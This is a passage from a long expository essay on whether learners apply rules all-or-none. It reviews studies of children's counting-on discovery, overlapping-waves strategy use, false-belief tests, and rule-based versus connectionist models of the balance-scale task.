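Siegler then sorted the trials by the method the child reported using. On trials where children reported counting on, the size of the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times, a better fit than in earlier studies or in his own data as a whole. On trials where they reported something else, it never explained as much as 40%. The reports could hardly have separated the times so well if they had little to do with what the children did.

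The average can fit an account that is wrong about nearly two-thirds of the trials. Suppose that counting on takes one second per count, that children use it on 36% of trials whatever the sum, and that the other trials average three seconds regardless of the numbers. Average time then rises by 0.36 seconds each time the smaller number goes up by one, so the averages still form a straight line. A researcher who assumed that everyone was counting on would conclude that children count at nearly three numbers a second. Similarly, adults' times in the mental-arithmetic experiments fitted a single smooth curve until researchers separated calculation from retrieval.

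### Dating a discovery to a single trial

Siegler and his graduate student Eric Jenkins wanted to see children begin to count on. They chose four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing how, gave them addition problems over many weeks, and asked after each problem how they had solved it. The children had learned at school to count everything from one, and the experimenters taught them no other method.

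Siegler's 1988 paper, written while the study was still under way, reports that seven of nine children discovered counting on. The schedule was seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) summarises Siegler and Jenkins's 1989 book, which gives the figure as seven of eight children over 11 weeks. The book's figure should replace the interim one. Jones and VanLehn also give a different schedule, about 15 problems once a week, but on either schedule a child solved more than 150 problems.

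Siegler and Jenkins filmed the sessions, so they could identify the trial on which each child first counted on. Some children did it within the first five sessions and others only between the 25th and the 30th. Some realised that they had found a new, quicker way to add, while others didn't notice they were doing anything different.

The children made their discoveries on ordinary problems: 2 + 5, 4 + 1, 3 + 1, 1 + 24, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3. Some had already solved the same problem by another method. The children took longer than usual on the trial of the discovery and on the problems just before it, but their error rates did not indicate that these problems were especially hard for them. The old method also gave right answers, so a plot of accuracy would have shown little or no change at the moment of discovery.

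The first complete use of counting on can be dated, but here too the children had developed some of its parts earlier. At the start, a child adding 2 and 3 would count "1, 2" on one hand, "1, 2, 3" on the other, and then all the raised fingers from one to five. All eight children found a shortcut in which they counted only once, from one to five. Some then began to count the larger number first, still starting from one. To count on, they only had to leave out the numbers up to the larger one.

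Children who had discovered counting on did not always use it afterward. Partway through the study, Siegler and Jenkins introduced problems such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23, which are tedious to solve by counting from one but easy by counting on. Within two sessions, according to the 1988 paper, counting on rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted at all. It stayed common when the experimenters went back to problems like 7 + 4.

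According to the 1988 paper, the large numbers seemed to prompt some children to discover counting on and to make others, who already knew it, use it more. Jones and VanLehn report that the finished study supported only the second effect. Since the kind of problem can change how often a learner uses a strategy it already has, testing a person or a machine on only one kind can be misleading.

The 15% and 65% figures come from the interim report and leave out trials on which a child remembered the answer or guessed. They also pool the children, so the 15% may include some who had not yet discovered counting on. It is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a typical discoverer used the new strategy. The speed of the rise is more informative, because two sessions is short compared with the weeks that some children took to make the discovery.

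### Why a better strategy can spread slowly

Siegler and his colleagues wrote a computer program to explain how children choose among the strategies they know. The version in the 1988 paper has three strategies: counting from one, counting on and retrieval from memory. Each strategy has a strength that depends on how fast and accurate it has been, both on the current problem and on all problems so far. For a new problem, the strength depends only on the overall record.

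Given a sum, the program picks a strategy at random, with the odds weighted by strength:

probability of choosing *s* = strength of *s* ÷ total strength of all strategies

If the program picks a counting strategy, it has some chance of a slip at every count. If it picks retrieval, it draws one of the answers associated with the problem, again with weighted odds. In Siegler's example, the answer 3 has 0.80 of the total associative strength of 1.00 for 2 + 1, so the program draws it 80% of the time. The program gives the answer it has drawn only if the association is stronger than a set level, which Siegler calls the confidence criterion. Otherwise it picks a strategy again.

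After each answer, the program strengthens the link between the problem and the answer it gave, whether or not the answer was right. It also updates the record of the strategy it used. A newly discovered strategy has no record, so Siegler gives it temporary "novelty points" to make sure it gets tried. These points fade as the program gains experience with the strategy.

The choice rule alone can turn a sudden discovery into a gradual change in use. Suppose the old strategies have a combined strength of 9 and a new one starts with a strength of 1, so the program uses the new strategy on 10% of trials. If the old strategies keep their strength, the new strategy's share rises to 25% when its strength reaches 3, 50% at 9, and 75% at 27. Even if the new strategy gave the right answer every time from its first use, the program would keep using the old ones as long as they had any strength.

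Which strategy a child uses depends partly on the problem, though. On 9 + 1, counting on takes one count and counting from one takes ten. On 5 + 5, counting on takes five counts and counting from one takes ten, but young children find each count harder when they start from a number other than one. With the number of counts and this added difficulty both built in, the program learns to count on for 9 + 1 and, for a while, to count from one for 5 + 5. Kindergartners and first graders show the same preference. A child who counts from one on 5 + 5 may therefore already know how to count on.

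The program eventually replaces both kinds of counting with retrieval. Each correct count strengthens the link between the problem and the right answer, until the program can recall the answer without counting. Early mistakes don't prevent this. A version for multiplication got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten attempts, but its calculations produced 72 more often than any other answer, and by the end of the learning phase it was right 99% of the time.

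The shift from counting to retrieval is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about rules. Counting gives the right answer for any two whole numbers if the child makes no mistakes, while a remembered answer works for only one problem. As she moves to retrieval, she becomes faster and more accurate but uses a general procedure less often. Her rising accuracy has little to do with learning a rule, since she had one at the start.

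The program resembles children in which problems it finds hard, which mistakes it makes and when it uses each strategy. This is decent support for the idea that children keep a running score for each strategy, but it doesn't establish it. The 1988 version also doesn't explain how children discover strategies, because Siegler supplied all three. *SCADS*, a later simulation, can also discover new ones. It finds the same strategies as children in the same order, without having to fail first. It then applies a new strategy narrowly until challenging problems lead it to use the strategy more widely.

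Jones and VanLehn built a program that makes the transition in a different way. It keeps track of the conditions under which each step of its counting procedure succeeds. Once it has enough experience, it adds or removes a condition, and some of these changes have no visible effect until a later one alters how it counts. As in *SCADS*, the new strategy appears on a particular trial after a long preparation. The children's records fit either kind of process, so we can't tell from them what happens before a discovery.

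### Overlapping waves

Siegler extended these findings into a general account of development, which he called overlapping waves. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, lists the main claims. Children and adults typically have several ways of thinking about a given kind of problem. They choose sensibly among these from early on and get better at choosing with experience. People develop partly by gaining new ways of thinking and partly by changing how often they use the ones they have. On a graph of frequency of use against age or experience, each strategy forms a wave that rises and later falls, and several waves overlap at any moment.

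*Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (Van der Ven, Boom and colleagues, 2012) reports weekly tests of 98 children over eight weeks as they learned single-digit multiplication, a task quite unlike counting on. A statistical model of overlapping waves fitted the changes in their strategies. Children who used more mature strategies also tended to be more accurate, and the two improved together. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, predicted both the maturity of a child's strategies and the chance of a slip in carrying them out. These correspond to the strategies' shares and accuracies in the mixture formula.

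*Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model* (De Bordes, Boom and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar statistical model to a task that clearly has a general rule. Sixty-six Dutch children, aged about 11, saw rows of interlocking gears on a screen and had to say which way the last gear would turn, given the direction of the first. A child can trace the push from gear to gear with a finger, label the gears "left, right, left, right", or skip along every other gear. The best strategy is to count the gears. If the number is even, the first and last gears turn in opposite directions, and if it is odd, they turn the same way.

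Children explained their method after every third problem, giving ten reports each. The strategies followed the expected order, from tracing to counting, and strategies later in the order were faster and more accurate. But individual children moved backwards as well as forwards through the order and occasionally skipped a strategy.

The good fit of these statistical models is weaker evidence against an all-or-none switch than it seems. The models assume that each child has a position on one continuous scale of maturity, and that this position determines how likely each strategy is. A good fit shows that the strategies can be ordered along the scale and that their frequencies rise and fall along it, but a child could still jump a long way between two sessions. The individual reports are stronger evidence, because they show the same child using different strategies on the same kind of problem.

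In *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition*, Kuhn, Garcia-Mila and colleagues (1995) included adults to test whether such mixtures are common only while a child is moving from one strategy to the next. Community college students and preadolescents came to two sessions a week for ten weeks and tried to work out which factors affected an outcome, in one problem about physical things and another about people. A valid strategy, such as comparing two cases that differ in only one respect, works whatever the subject matter.

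Both groups improved, but most individuals, including the adults, mixed valid and invalid strategies. In the sixth week Kuhn and colleagues replaced both problems with new ones, and the participants kept their progress. So people had strategies general enough to carry over to new material but didn't always use them. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that testing someone once gives an incomplete and often misleading picture of how they approach a problem.

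Children do not simply use fewer strategies as they get older. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third and fifth graders used the same nine strategies for problems such as 34 + 68, but that individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders did.

### Abrupt change after a lesson

In *Learning in Waves* (Bower, 2001), Siegler said that about 50 microgenetic studies had agreed that learning is usually gradual, with children returning to older strategies after a better one appears. Many of those studies, however, gave children little or no direct teaching. Alibali tested whether a lesson would make the change more abrupt.

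She used problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, where the answer is 7 but many children add up all the numbers and write 17. The final sample was 143 third and fourth graders who had got all six problems wrong on a first test. In a session of about 40 minutes, they took this test, worked on three more problems under one of five conditions, and then took a second test of six problems. Children in the control condition got no comment on their answers, and children in the feedback condition heard only whether they were right. Children in the other three conditions also heard whether they were right, and got a short lesson if they were wrong. Depending on the condition, the lesson gave a principle (both sides must come to the same amount), an analogy (a see-saw has to balance) or a procedure (the same number is on both sides, so just add the others).

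Alibali called a change abrupt if a child dropped every strategy from the first test and adopted at least one new one, counting both speech and gesture. Of the 117 children who changed their strategies at all, 24% did so abruptly. The other 76% kept at least one old strategy. The lesson made a large difference:

| Condition | Children | Changed abruptly | Described a new, correct strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
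| Control | 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Feedback | 29 | 10% | 0% |
| Principle | 28 | 14% | 11% |
| Analogy | 28 | 21% | 32% |
| Procedure | 32 | 47% | 78% |

These percentages are shares of all the children in each condition, so about 15 of the 28 children who changed abruptly had been taught the procedure. Children who began with few signs of mixed strategies were also more likely to change abruptly.

Some children changed abruptly to an incorrect strategy. Of the 34 children who took up a correct strategy in speech, 56% changed abruptly, compared with 47% of the 19 who took up an incorrect one. This difference could easily be due to chance.

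The correct strategy could also be narrow. The procedure works only if the same number appears on both sides of the equation. Of the children who learned it, 91% improved on a written test, but by an average of only about six problems out of 18. Almost none of them could solve problems like 4 + 6 + 8 = 7 + __. Only 36% of the children who heard the see-saw analogy improved, but those who did improved by about 12 problems.

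Five children in the procedure group seem to have concluded that they should add the first two numbers. This shortcut gives the right answer to every problem of the form they had practised, but on 5 + 7 + 6 = 5 + __ it gives 12 instead of 13. If tested only on the practised form, these children would have appeared to learn a rule suddenly, which is a good reason to doubt that a sudden jump in accuracy shows that a learner has found a rule.

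Alibali suggests that gradual change may lead to more flexible learning, and Bower reports that abrupt learners did much worse on new problems with multiplication. But the children who were taught the procedure changed more abruptly and also learned something narrower. The lesson could have caused both, in which case the abruptness itself did no harm.

The 24% may also be too high. Alibali calculated that a child with two strategies had a 0.0002 chance of failing to show one of them on a test, given six chances in speech and six in gesture. This calculation assumes that the child uses both equally often and that speech and gesture vary independently. If a child used a strategy only 10% of the time, the chance of missing it in 12 opportunities would be 28%. A child who still had an old strategy but rarely used it could easily look as if she had abandoned it. Still, the large difference between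 the conditions is hard to explain by missed strategies, and it suggests that the pace of change depends partly on how people learn.

### Months of passing and failing

In the best-known false-belief test, a character called Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while she is away. The child has to say where Sally will look. *Processing False Beliefs in Preschool Children and Adults* describes the usual expectation of all-or-none performance, in which a child who can reason about false beliefs answers correctly and one who can't repeatedly gives the wrong location. Group averages rise from 20–30% correct at age three to about 80% at five.

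In *Bayesian change-point analysis reveals developmental change in a classic theory of mind* (2016), Baker, Leslie and colleagues followed 52 children in the United States and Britain. They tested each child about once a month, for 21 trials on average, changed the story and objects every time, and never said whether an answer was right. For each record, they compared a description in which the child's chance of passing stayed the same throughout with one in which it changed once.

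Nine children passed their first three trials, and nearly all of them went on passing. Of the other 43, only about five went suddenly from nearly always failing to nearly always passing. Others changed less completely, for example from passing 12% of the time to passing 50%. Ten children passed between 10% and 90% of the time for months, with no clear sign of change. Two children had almost the same overall score, about 50%, but one had jumped from nearly always failing to nearly always passing and the other had wavered throughout.

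Malinda Carpenter, a psychologist who was not involved, told Science News in *Learning curve not so smooth* that such a low level of sudden insight would surprise many researchers if others could replicate it. However, the evidence for most individual children was thin, with about two-thirds of the 43 records only weakly favouring either description. The analysis also did not test for a steady climb, so it can't rule out that some children improved gradually.

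Baker and colleagues think their results best fit children who already have the ability but can't always express it. To say where Sally will look, a child has to hold back what she herself knows to be true, and how well she does this may vary from day to day. In that case, she has the rule but uses it on only some trials.

Children who scored between failure and success may have been guessing. Baker and colleagues recorded whether each answer was right, not how the child reached it. A child who guesses between two places will be right about half the time, so over 20 trials her results would look much like those of a child who understands false beliefs and applies the idea half the time. Five children also did a version in which Sally sees the toy move, and they were right nearly every time, so at least those five were not guessing at everything. The study is good evidence that performance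 can stay between failure and success for months, but much weaker evidence about what children understood during that time.

### Doubts about the reports and the strategies

The arithmetic studies avoid this problem by identifying a strategy on each trial, but they rely heavily on children's own reports. A child might report the method she learned at school or the one that is easiest to describe. Siegler's solution times are the best answer to this worry. They cannot confirm any single report, but they make it very unlikely that children mostly invented the mixture of strategies. If children had counted on from the larger number in every trial and only sometimes said so, the smaller number should have predicted their solution times equally well whatever they reported.

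Asking children for explanations may change what they do, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. In Alibali's control condition, 35% of the children showed a new strategy on the second test after only solving and explaining problems. All of these new strategies appeared only in gesture, and Alibali accepts that some may have been present from the start. Bower reports Siegler's view that children learn more when teachers ask them to explain why right answers are right and wrong answers are wrong. Asking for explanations could therefore lead a child to make a discovery sooner or to try more methods than she otherwise would.

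Dense testing also gives children extra practice. Kuhn and colleagues regard this as part of the method's purpose, since practice may speed up a change that otherwise resembles the natural one. Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method* notes the objection that this blurs the line between development and learning, but says the changes seem comparable to those in longer studies. The objection has little bearing on whether a learner can have a rule without always using it. If extra practice leads a child to discover counting on, researchers can still see whether she uses it on the next problem.

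A more serious difficulty is that a strategy need not be a rule. Retrieval isn't a rule, and neither is the procedure Alibali taught. Counting on is a general method, but a child might at first know it only as a trick for adding one or two. If so, when she counts from one on 5 + 5, she may simply not know that the trick works there, rather than be neglecting a rule she has. The narrow early use of new strategies in *SCADS* would also fit this reading.

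The problems with large numbers are some evidence against this. Children who already knew how to count on began to do so far more often within two sessions, without being taught, and continued to do so on ordinary sums. They seem to have had little left to learn about how the method worked. Kuhn and colleagues provide stronger evidence of generality, because their participants applied valid strategies to entirely new problems while still mixing them with invalid ones. In the gear task, a child who counts the gears and applies the odd-or-even rule has a method that works for a row of any length, and the records include moves back to less advanced strategies.

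### The premise that fails

Together these studies refute premise 2 of the argument, that a learner who has a rule applies it on every trial. The premise is universal, so a few clear exceptions disprove it, and the exceptions include adults as well as children. Accuracy therefore need not jump when a learner acquires a rule, because the learner may keep using other strategies for weeks.

Premise 1, that a learner either holds a rule or lacks it, is largely consistent with these experiments. If it is true, we would expect discoveries that researchers can date to one trial. However, children used partial strategies before they discovered counting on, which suggests that a child can have some of a rule's components before she has the whole. The experiments did not mainly test Premise 3, that a learner who applies the rule answers correctly, but children do make slips when they count.

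A defender of the argument could weaken its premise to say that learners apply a rule nearly always once they have had time to get used to it, but then we would expect accuracy to rise slowly while they are getting used to it. The weaker premise may well be true of the counting-on strategy, or of the odd-or-even rule for gears.

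## The balance-scale dispute

Children in the addition studies kept using older strategies after finding a better one, so their slow improvement was compatible with having a rule. Some psychologists argue, however, that children who gradually get better at predicting how a balance scale will tip need not have any rule in mind. They have built a neural network that improves in much the same way without storing a rule.

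Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget introduced the balance-scale task in 1958. A child sees a beam on a central support, with evenly spaced pegs along each arm. The experimenter holds the beam still with a pin, puts some identical weights on one peg on each side, and asks whether the beam would tip left, tip right or stay level without the pin. The beam tips toward the side with more torque, or turning force, which is the number of weights on a side multiplied by their distance from the support.

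### Four rules and six kinds of problem

In 1976 Siegler proposed that children answer by one of four rules:

- **Rule I:** The side with more weights goes down. If the numbers are equal, the beam balances.
- **Rule II:** The same, except that if the numbers are equal, the side with the greater distance goes down.
- **Rule III:** Always consider both weight and distance, and guess or muddle through when they point to different sides.
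- **Rule IV:** Work out the torque on each side and compare.

Suppose three weights hang on the third peg on the left and five on the first peg on the right. The torques are 9 and 5, so the left side goes down. A child using Rule I says "right", because five is more than three. A child using Rule II also says "right", because she looks at distance only when the numbers of weights are equal. A child using Rule III sees that weight favours the right and distance the left, so she guesses. Only Rule IV reliably gives "left". Later researchers found that some older children add instead of multiplying. They get 3 + 3 = 6 on the left and 5 + 1 = 6 on the right, so they say the beam will balance.

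To separate Rule I from Rule II, a researcher needs a problem with equal numbers of weights, such as five on the first peg against five on the third. Rule I gives "balance" and Rule II gives the right answer. Siegler used six types of problem, chosen so that each rule would produce its own pattern of successes and failures. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, list the share of right answers to expect, counting a guess among three answers as right a third of the time:

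| Problem type | Difference between the sides | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight | Weight only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance | Distance only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict-weight | Both; side with more weights falls | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict-distance | Both; side with greater distance falls | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
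| Conflict-balance | Both; beam stays level | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III gets worse at conflict-weight problems, although she now understands more about the scale. Whether her accuracy curve rises or falls at that point depends on the mix of problems in the test.

Only Rule IV is a rule in the strict sense of a procedure that always gives the right answer. The other three are strategies. But Rule II gives the right answer on every distance problem, so a child who moves from Rule I to Rule II acquires a rule for those problems. Most of the dispute has been about whether this change is sudden.

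### A definition that requires a jump

The psychologists who think children use rules on the balance-scale task also define a rule strictly. Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, require behaviour to be regular, consistent and discontinuous, among other things. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, explain that behaviour is consistent if a child's answers match what the rule predicts, and regular if the same pattern turns up in different parts of the test. It is discontinuous if the child changes suddenly from one type of behaviour to another.

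The last criterion makes the disputed premise part of the definition. Two children might both answer every distance problem correctly, including problems unlike any they have seen. If one began to do so overnight and the other improved over several months, only the first has a rule by this definition, even though the two now behave identically. Jansen and colleagues apply the criterion this way. They doubt that Rule III is a proper rule, partly because children seem to move into it gradually.

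A better reason to look for jumps is that a child's answers should change abruptly if she replaces one procedure with another, whereas a growing sensitivity to distance might change them gradually. A jump would then be evidence for a rule, but not part of its definition.

### Looking for signs of a sudden change

Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase Transition from Rule I to Rule II*, gave a pencil-and-paper version of the task to 314 children aged six to ten. They took their predictions from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how a smooth change in conditions can produce a sudden change in outcome. Very pure water, for instance, can stay liquid several degrees below zero and then freeze all at once, but the ice won't melt until it has warmed to zero. Between those temperatures, whether there is water or ice depends on which way the temperature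 has been moving, an effect called hysteresis. In the experiment, the smoothly changing condition was how noticeable the difference in distance was, and the outcome was whether the child took that difference into account.

Some of the predictions concerned scores on two short tests, for which the analysis counted three distance problems, one weight problem and one conflict-distance problem. A child using Rule I should get only the weight problem right, for a score of one, while a child using Rule II should score four. If children jump between these rules, scores should cluster at one and four, with few in between. Both tests showed clear peaks at these two scores, but some children scored in between. On the first test, 52% of children scored one, 24% scored four and 13% scored two or three. On the second, the figures were 36%, 30% and 20%.

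Another series of nine distance problems tested for jumps and hysteresis. Both sides always had the same number of weights. At first the stack on the right was one peg further out than the stack on the left. It moved out by one peg per problem until the difference was five pegs, then came back in the same way. Writing 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, a child's record could take several forms:

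- **Sudden jump, such as 000111111:** The child begins to use distance when the difference reaches four pegs and never stops.
- **Hysteresis, such as 000111100:** She begins at four pegs but continues down to three on the way back.
- **Graded pattern, such as 000111000:** She is right whenever the difference is at least four pegs and wrong whenever it is smaller.

Schapiro and McClelland obtained the original records and report the counts in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*. Sudden jumps appeared in 26 children, hysteresis in 7 and a graded pattern in 11. About two-thirds of the children never changed, with 100 wrong throughout and 102 right throughout. Another 50 fitted none of these descriptions, and 18 had answers missing. In a control series, the difference in distance stayed at three pegs while the weights gradually changed from black to white and back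 to black. Nine children showed a sudden jump in that series, and none showed hysteresis or a graded pattern.

Jansen and van der Maas also predicted that scores would have two sharper peaks on problems with more weights, but this fifth sign did not appear. They found the other four and concluded that the change from Rule I to Rule II is discontinuous. Hysteresis mattered most to their case because they regarded it as sufficient evidence of a discontinuity.

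Seven children out of 314 is a small basis for that conclusion. There were more sudden jumps, but 13 of the 26 consist of one wrong answer on the first problem followed by eight right ones. A child who already used distance could produce that record by slipping once at the start or overlooking a one-peg difference. Only 11 children jumped when the difference was four or five pegs. The nine jumps in the control series also show that some children change their answers even when the distances stay the same, although Jansen and colleagues suggest that seeing a run of distance problems may have led these children to consider distance.

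### A network that stores no rules

James McClelland, who also argued against rules for the English past tense, published a neural network for the balance scale in 1989. For each side of the scale, it has one input unit for each possible number of weights and one for each possible peg, making 20 in total. The weight inputs feed two intermediate units, and the distance inputs feed two others. These four units feed two outputs, one for "left goes down" and one for "right goes down". After each training problem, a standard procedure slightly adjusts the connection strengths to move the outputs closer to the right answer.

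The training set contained all 625 combinations of one to five weights placed one to five pegs from the fulcrum on each side. McClelland added nine extra copies of every problem in which the distances were equal. The extra copies made weight the more useful clue during training, and the network learned to rely on weight before distance, as young children seem to. He acknowledged that children may favour weight for another reason, such as distance being harder to judge.

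Each output varies continuously between 0 and 1, but the researchers converted it into one of three answers. A left output above two-thirds counts as "left goes down", one below one-third counts as "right goes down", and anything in between counts as "balance". Suppose the left output for a distance problem climbs during training from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.70. The first two values count as "balance", which is wrong, and the third counts as "left goes down", which is right. The answer changes abruptly even though the network has changed gradually. A larger difference in distance pushes the output further from 0.50, so the network tends to get those problems right earlier in training.

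This is enough to produce scores with peaks at one and four. When Schapiro and McClelland gave the 1989 network the children's problems, treating each test session as one child, both peaks appeared. But the network showed no sudden jumps or hysteresis. Nothing about it could change during a test, so it always gave the same answer to the same problem.

They made two additions. One was a little random noise in the input to the units. The other was a separate level of attention for weight and for distance, which could change during the test. The activation of an intermediate unit became

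activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g* × input))

where *g* is the level of attention. With an input of 1, raising *g* from 1 to 1.5 raises the activation from 0.73 to 0.82, so the same difference in distance has a larger effect.

After each problem, a procedure adjusted attention to bring the network's two outputs closer to the definite values for the answer it had just given, without using the correct answer. Outputs of 0.83 and 0.21, for example, count as "left goes down", so the adjustment brought them closer to 1 and 0. A network that had just answered one problem on the basis of distance could therefore become a little more likely to do so on the next, even if the difference in distance was smaller. This carry-over can produce a jump or hysteresis.

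| Pattern | Children, main series | Children, control series | 1989 network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 2.9% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Graded | 3.5% | 0% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network also improved from the first short test to the second, as the children had. A system that stores no rules and changes only gradually can therefore produce all four signs, so they no longer prove that a child has switched from one rule to another. The match is imperfect, because the network rarely jumped at large differences in distance, while more of the children did.

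### Children between the rules

Schapiro and McClelland also looked at children who scored one on the first short test and higher on the second. If these children had jumped from Rule I to Rule II, they should have scored four on the second test. Of the 54 children, 31 (57%) scored two or three. In the network, the figure was 89%. Schapiro and McClelland took this as a sign that change in children is often graded, but accepted that some children change more abruptly.

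However, occasional mistakes could produce the same figure. Jansen and van der Maas had estimated that, on the second test, children using Rule II got each distance problem right 84% of the time and children using Rule I got it right 3% of the time. With an 84% chance on each of three problems, a child gets all three right 59% of the time. Many children who had jumped straight to Rule II would therefore score two or three, and a few who still used Rule I would reach two by luck.

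Suppose that 41 of the 155 children who scored one on the first test had switched completely to Rule II by the second, and nearly all the others had kept Rule I. Given the estimated rates of success on each type of problem, about 54 children should improve, about 30 of them to a score of two or three. The actual number who scored two or three was 31. This agreement isn't independent evidence for jumps, because the rates were estimated from the same children by a method that assumes distinct rules. But it means that the 57% cannot rule out jumps.

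Knowing which distance problems the children missed would be more informative. On the second test, two of these problems had a distance difference of two pegs, and the third had a difference of one. Slips should be spread about evenly over the three, whereas a child with a weak sensitivity to distance should mostly miss the one-peg problem. The 11 graded patterns in the longer series are evidence of this kind. They are few, but none appeared in the control series, so they are unlikely to be just random errors.

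### Sorting children into classes

The estimates of 84% and 3% came from latent class analysis, a statistical method that has been a dispute of its own. Siegler had compared each child's answers with those expected from each rule, and assigned the child to a rule if there were few enough mismatches. In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997), Jansen and van der Maas objected that the cut-off was arbitrary. Latent class analysis instead assumes that the children belong to a number of hidden groups, and estimates the groups from the answers:

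P(answers) = Σ_c P(*c*) × Π_i P(answer *i* | *c*)

Here P(*c*) is the share of children in class *c*, and the last term is the chance that a child in that class gives a particular answer to problem *i*. The formula multiplies the chances for separate problems within a class, which assumes that one answer has no effect on another.

Suppose 60% of children use Rule I and 40% use Rule II, with the success rates above. Then about 24% of children should get all three distance problems right (0.6 × 0.03³ + 0.4 × 0.84³), and about 8% should get exactly one right. The analysis works backward from the recorded answers to find the class sizes and success rates that make those answers most probable. Researchers repeat it with different numbers of classes and choose the number that fits best after a penalty for added complexity.

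Schapiro and McClelland question whether there are distinct classes to find. If children's sensitivity to distance varied continuously, an analysis with enough classes could still describe their answers well, so a good fit doesn't establish that the classes are real. The version used in 2001 also assumed that children in the Rule I and Rule II classes had the same chance of success on all three distance problems, so a child who got the large differences right and the small one wrong would have appeared to have made a slip.

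The results also depend on how the researcher defines the classes. In the published analysis, which defined them separately for each test, the share of children using Rule II fell from 39% on the first test to 32% on the second, although scores had risen. When Schapiro and McClelland used the classes from the first test for both, the share rose from 39% to 50%. With the classes from the second test, it rose from 24% to 32%.

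Other critics have focused on small classes. Quinlan and colleagues had used latent class analysis to study a different type of network, which adds units as it learns, and found that it never mastered torque and acquired some rules nobody had seen in people. In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) replied that the method tends to find small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret, so some of the strange rules might not be real. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007) then ran new simulations, reported in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, in which the method detected small classes reliably. A later simulation, described by Hofman and colleagues, partly supports both sides. With classes of 20 people, the method found the right number of classes and put people in the right ones, but its estimates of how each class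 answered were imprecise.

The objection about small classes matters less for Rule I and Rule II, the two largest classes in most of the children's data. The assumption that classes exist matters much more, because it is what the two sides disagree about.

### Rules that also look gradual

A program with explicit rules can produce graded answers. The program in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003), by van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas, uses distance on a problem either fully or not at all. It uses distance only if the difference is noticeable enough for it to retrieve the idea of distance from memory, and each use makes the idea easier to retrieve. If this effect is small, the program's answers are graded, right for large differences and wrong for small ones. A medium effect gives hysteresis, and a large one gives a sudden jump.

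Schapiro and McClelland point out that they had checked whether their network produces the patterns as often as children do, but nobody had done this for this program. They also note that the program's designers specify when sensitivity to weight and distance should change, while the network learns this from examples. These are reasons to prefer the network as a theory of development, but they don't show that a child with graded answers lacks a rule, because the program has rules and also gives graded answers.

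Siegler's overlapping waves theory offers another explanation for inconsistent answers, since a child might switch between Rule I and Rule II from one problem to the next. Schapiro and McClelland reply that this doesn't explain why a larger difference in distance should make her choose Rule II. The program by van Rijn and colleagues does explain it, because in that program the child uses distance when she notices it.

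Jansen and colleagues tested 420 children, gave them one of several sets of practice problems, then tested them again after the practice and two weeks later. Among children who began with Rule I and practised on distance problems with growing differences, an estimated 46% moved to Rule II, whether or not they saw which way the beam tipped. The figure was 6% in the comparison group, which practised on other problems without seeing the result. The experimenters assigned whole school classes to each condition, so differences between the classes may explain some of this gap.

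The change also lasted. Across all the conditions, 35 children moved from Rule I to Rule II between the first two tests, and 29 of them still used Rule II two weeks later. Of the 86 who had stayed with Rule I, 24 used Rule II by then. The extended network as built cannot explain a lasting gain, because Schapiro and McClelland reset its attention to the starting level before every test session. They had also tried letting the network adjust its connection strengths during the test. Those adjustments could in principle last, but the network then did worse on the second short test than on the first.

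By contrast, many children who began with Rule II moved to Rule III after seeing that some of their answers were wrong. But of the 23 who did, 19 had gone back to Rule II two weeks later, and none still used Rule III. Seeing their mistakes apparently made them less confident in Rule II but did not help them find a better strategy.

Solution times give less support to a strict version of the rules. Someone using Rule II has no reason to look at distance when the numbers of weights differ. Yet in *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task* (2003), van der Maas and Jansen found that children using Rule II took unexpectedly long on these problems. The children seemed to pay some attention to distance even when it didn't affect their answers. Jansen and colleagues respond that the times become regular and predictable if one redefines Rule II to allow for this. That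 may be right, but the times are weaker evidence for a definition adjusted to fit them than for one that had predicted them.

### The same task under different conditions

Hofman and colleagues, whose group includes Jansen and van der Maas, compared the two theories more directly. They used one set of answers from 779 people who took the paper test and another from children who played an online balance-scale game. The game allowed 20 seconds per problem, showed immediately whether each answer was right, and rewarded fast, correct answers.

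They compared a rule-based model with a hybrid model. In the rule-based model, each class of children does equally well on all problems of one type. In the hybrid model, success within a class can also depend on the difference in torque between the two sides, which shouldn't matter if children follow rules strictly. For the paper test, the rule-based model fitted better overall, and several of its nine classes matched known rules, including Rules I, II and IV. For the game, the hybrid model fitted better. None of its four classes clearly matched any of these three rules, and the children did better when the difference in torque was large.

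Hofman and colleagues also fitted a model with no rules, in which each child combines the two kinds of information:

θ = α × (difference in weights) + (1 − α) × (difference in distance)

The child says the right side will fall if θ is far enough above zero, the left side will fall if θ is far enough below zero, and the beam will balance otherwise. If there are three weights on the third peg on the left and five on the first peg on the right, the right side has two more weights, but they are two pegs closer to the support. If α is 0.7, θ is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.8, which favours the right. If α is 0.5, the two differences cancel and the child says the beam will balance. If α is 0.3, θ is −0.8, which correctly favours the left.

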